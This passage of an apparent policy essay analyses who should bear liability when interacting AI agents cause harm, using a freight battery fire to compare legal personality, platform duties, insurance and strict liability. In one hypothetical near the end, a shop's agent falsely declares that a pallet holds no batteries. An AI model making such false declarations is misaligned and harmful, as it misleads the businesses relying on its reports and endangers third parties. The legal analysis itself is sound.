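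Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient, according to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, companies, temples and other nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. A registered AI agent without such a person might give a victim a name to sue but leave nobody to answer questions. This practical objection is separate from whether an AI system could deserve blame.

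### Duties on the platform

The operator of a platform where agents interact can often see combinations of actions that the agents' owners can't. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation controls, shared systems with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. No participant can control the whole of a shared system, so there are some failures that no company can prevent alone. The report identifies who could act in each setting but doesn't recommend legal duties.

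Ayres and Balkin would require anyone who hosts an AI program for other people to make it reasonably safe if a reasonable person would know that it might cause harm. A similar duty could oblige the freight platform to require battery declarations, keep records and stop unsafe bookings, even though it hosts the agents' meeting place rather than the agents themselves. These duties resemble the payment block in Paliskara and colleagues' group orders.

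Making the platform pay for every accident would go too far, because a platform that earns only a small fee per delivery might ban all batteries, including safe ones. A negligence rule with specific duties would allow more useful trade, though the duties would need updating as new kinds of accident appeared. In open environments, there may be no operator to perform these duties.

The proposals would have the following effects on the battery fire:

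| Proposal | Who would pay the neighbour | Effect on prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Objective standards | Any owner whose agent took less than reasonable care | Could lead to three checks where one is enough |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | The same parties as now | None, because the loss is too small |
| Compulsory insurance for owners | The liable owners' insurers, up to the policy limits | Depends on whether insurers can see how the owners run their agents |
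| Harvard's animal categories | The three owners | Little, if officials judge each agent separately |
| A-corps | The companies running the agents, as far as their assets allow | Weak if those companies have little to lose |
| Platform duties | The platform, if it didn't require a declaration | One inexpensive check replaces three |

A platform duty would fit this fire best, but it wouldn't be enough alone. If the shop's agent falsely declared that the pallet contained no batteries, the platform would have met its duty, and the shop should pay. If the agent declared the batteries correctly and the haulier or warehouse ignored the warning, the business that ignored it should pay. Insurance would matter most if that business was the haulier.
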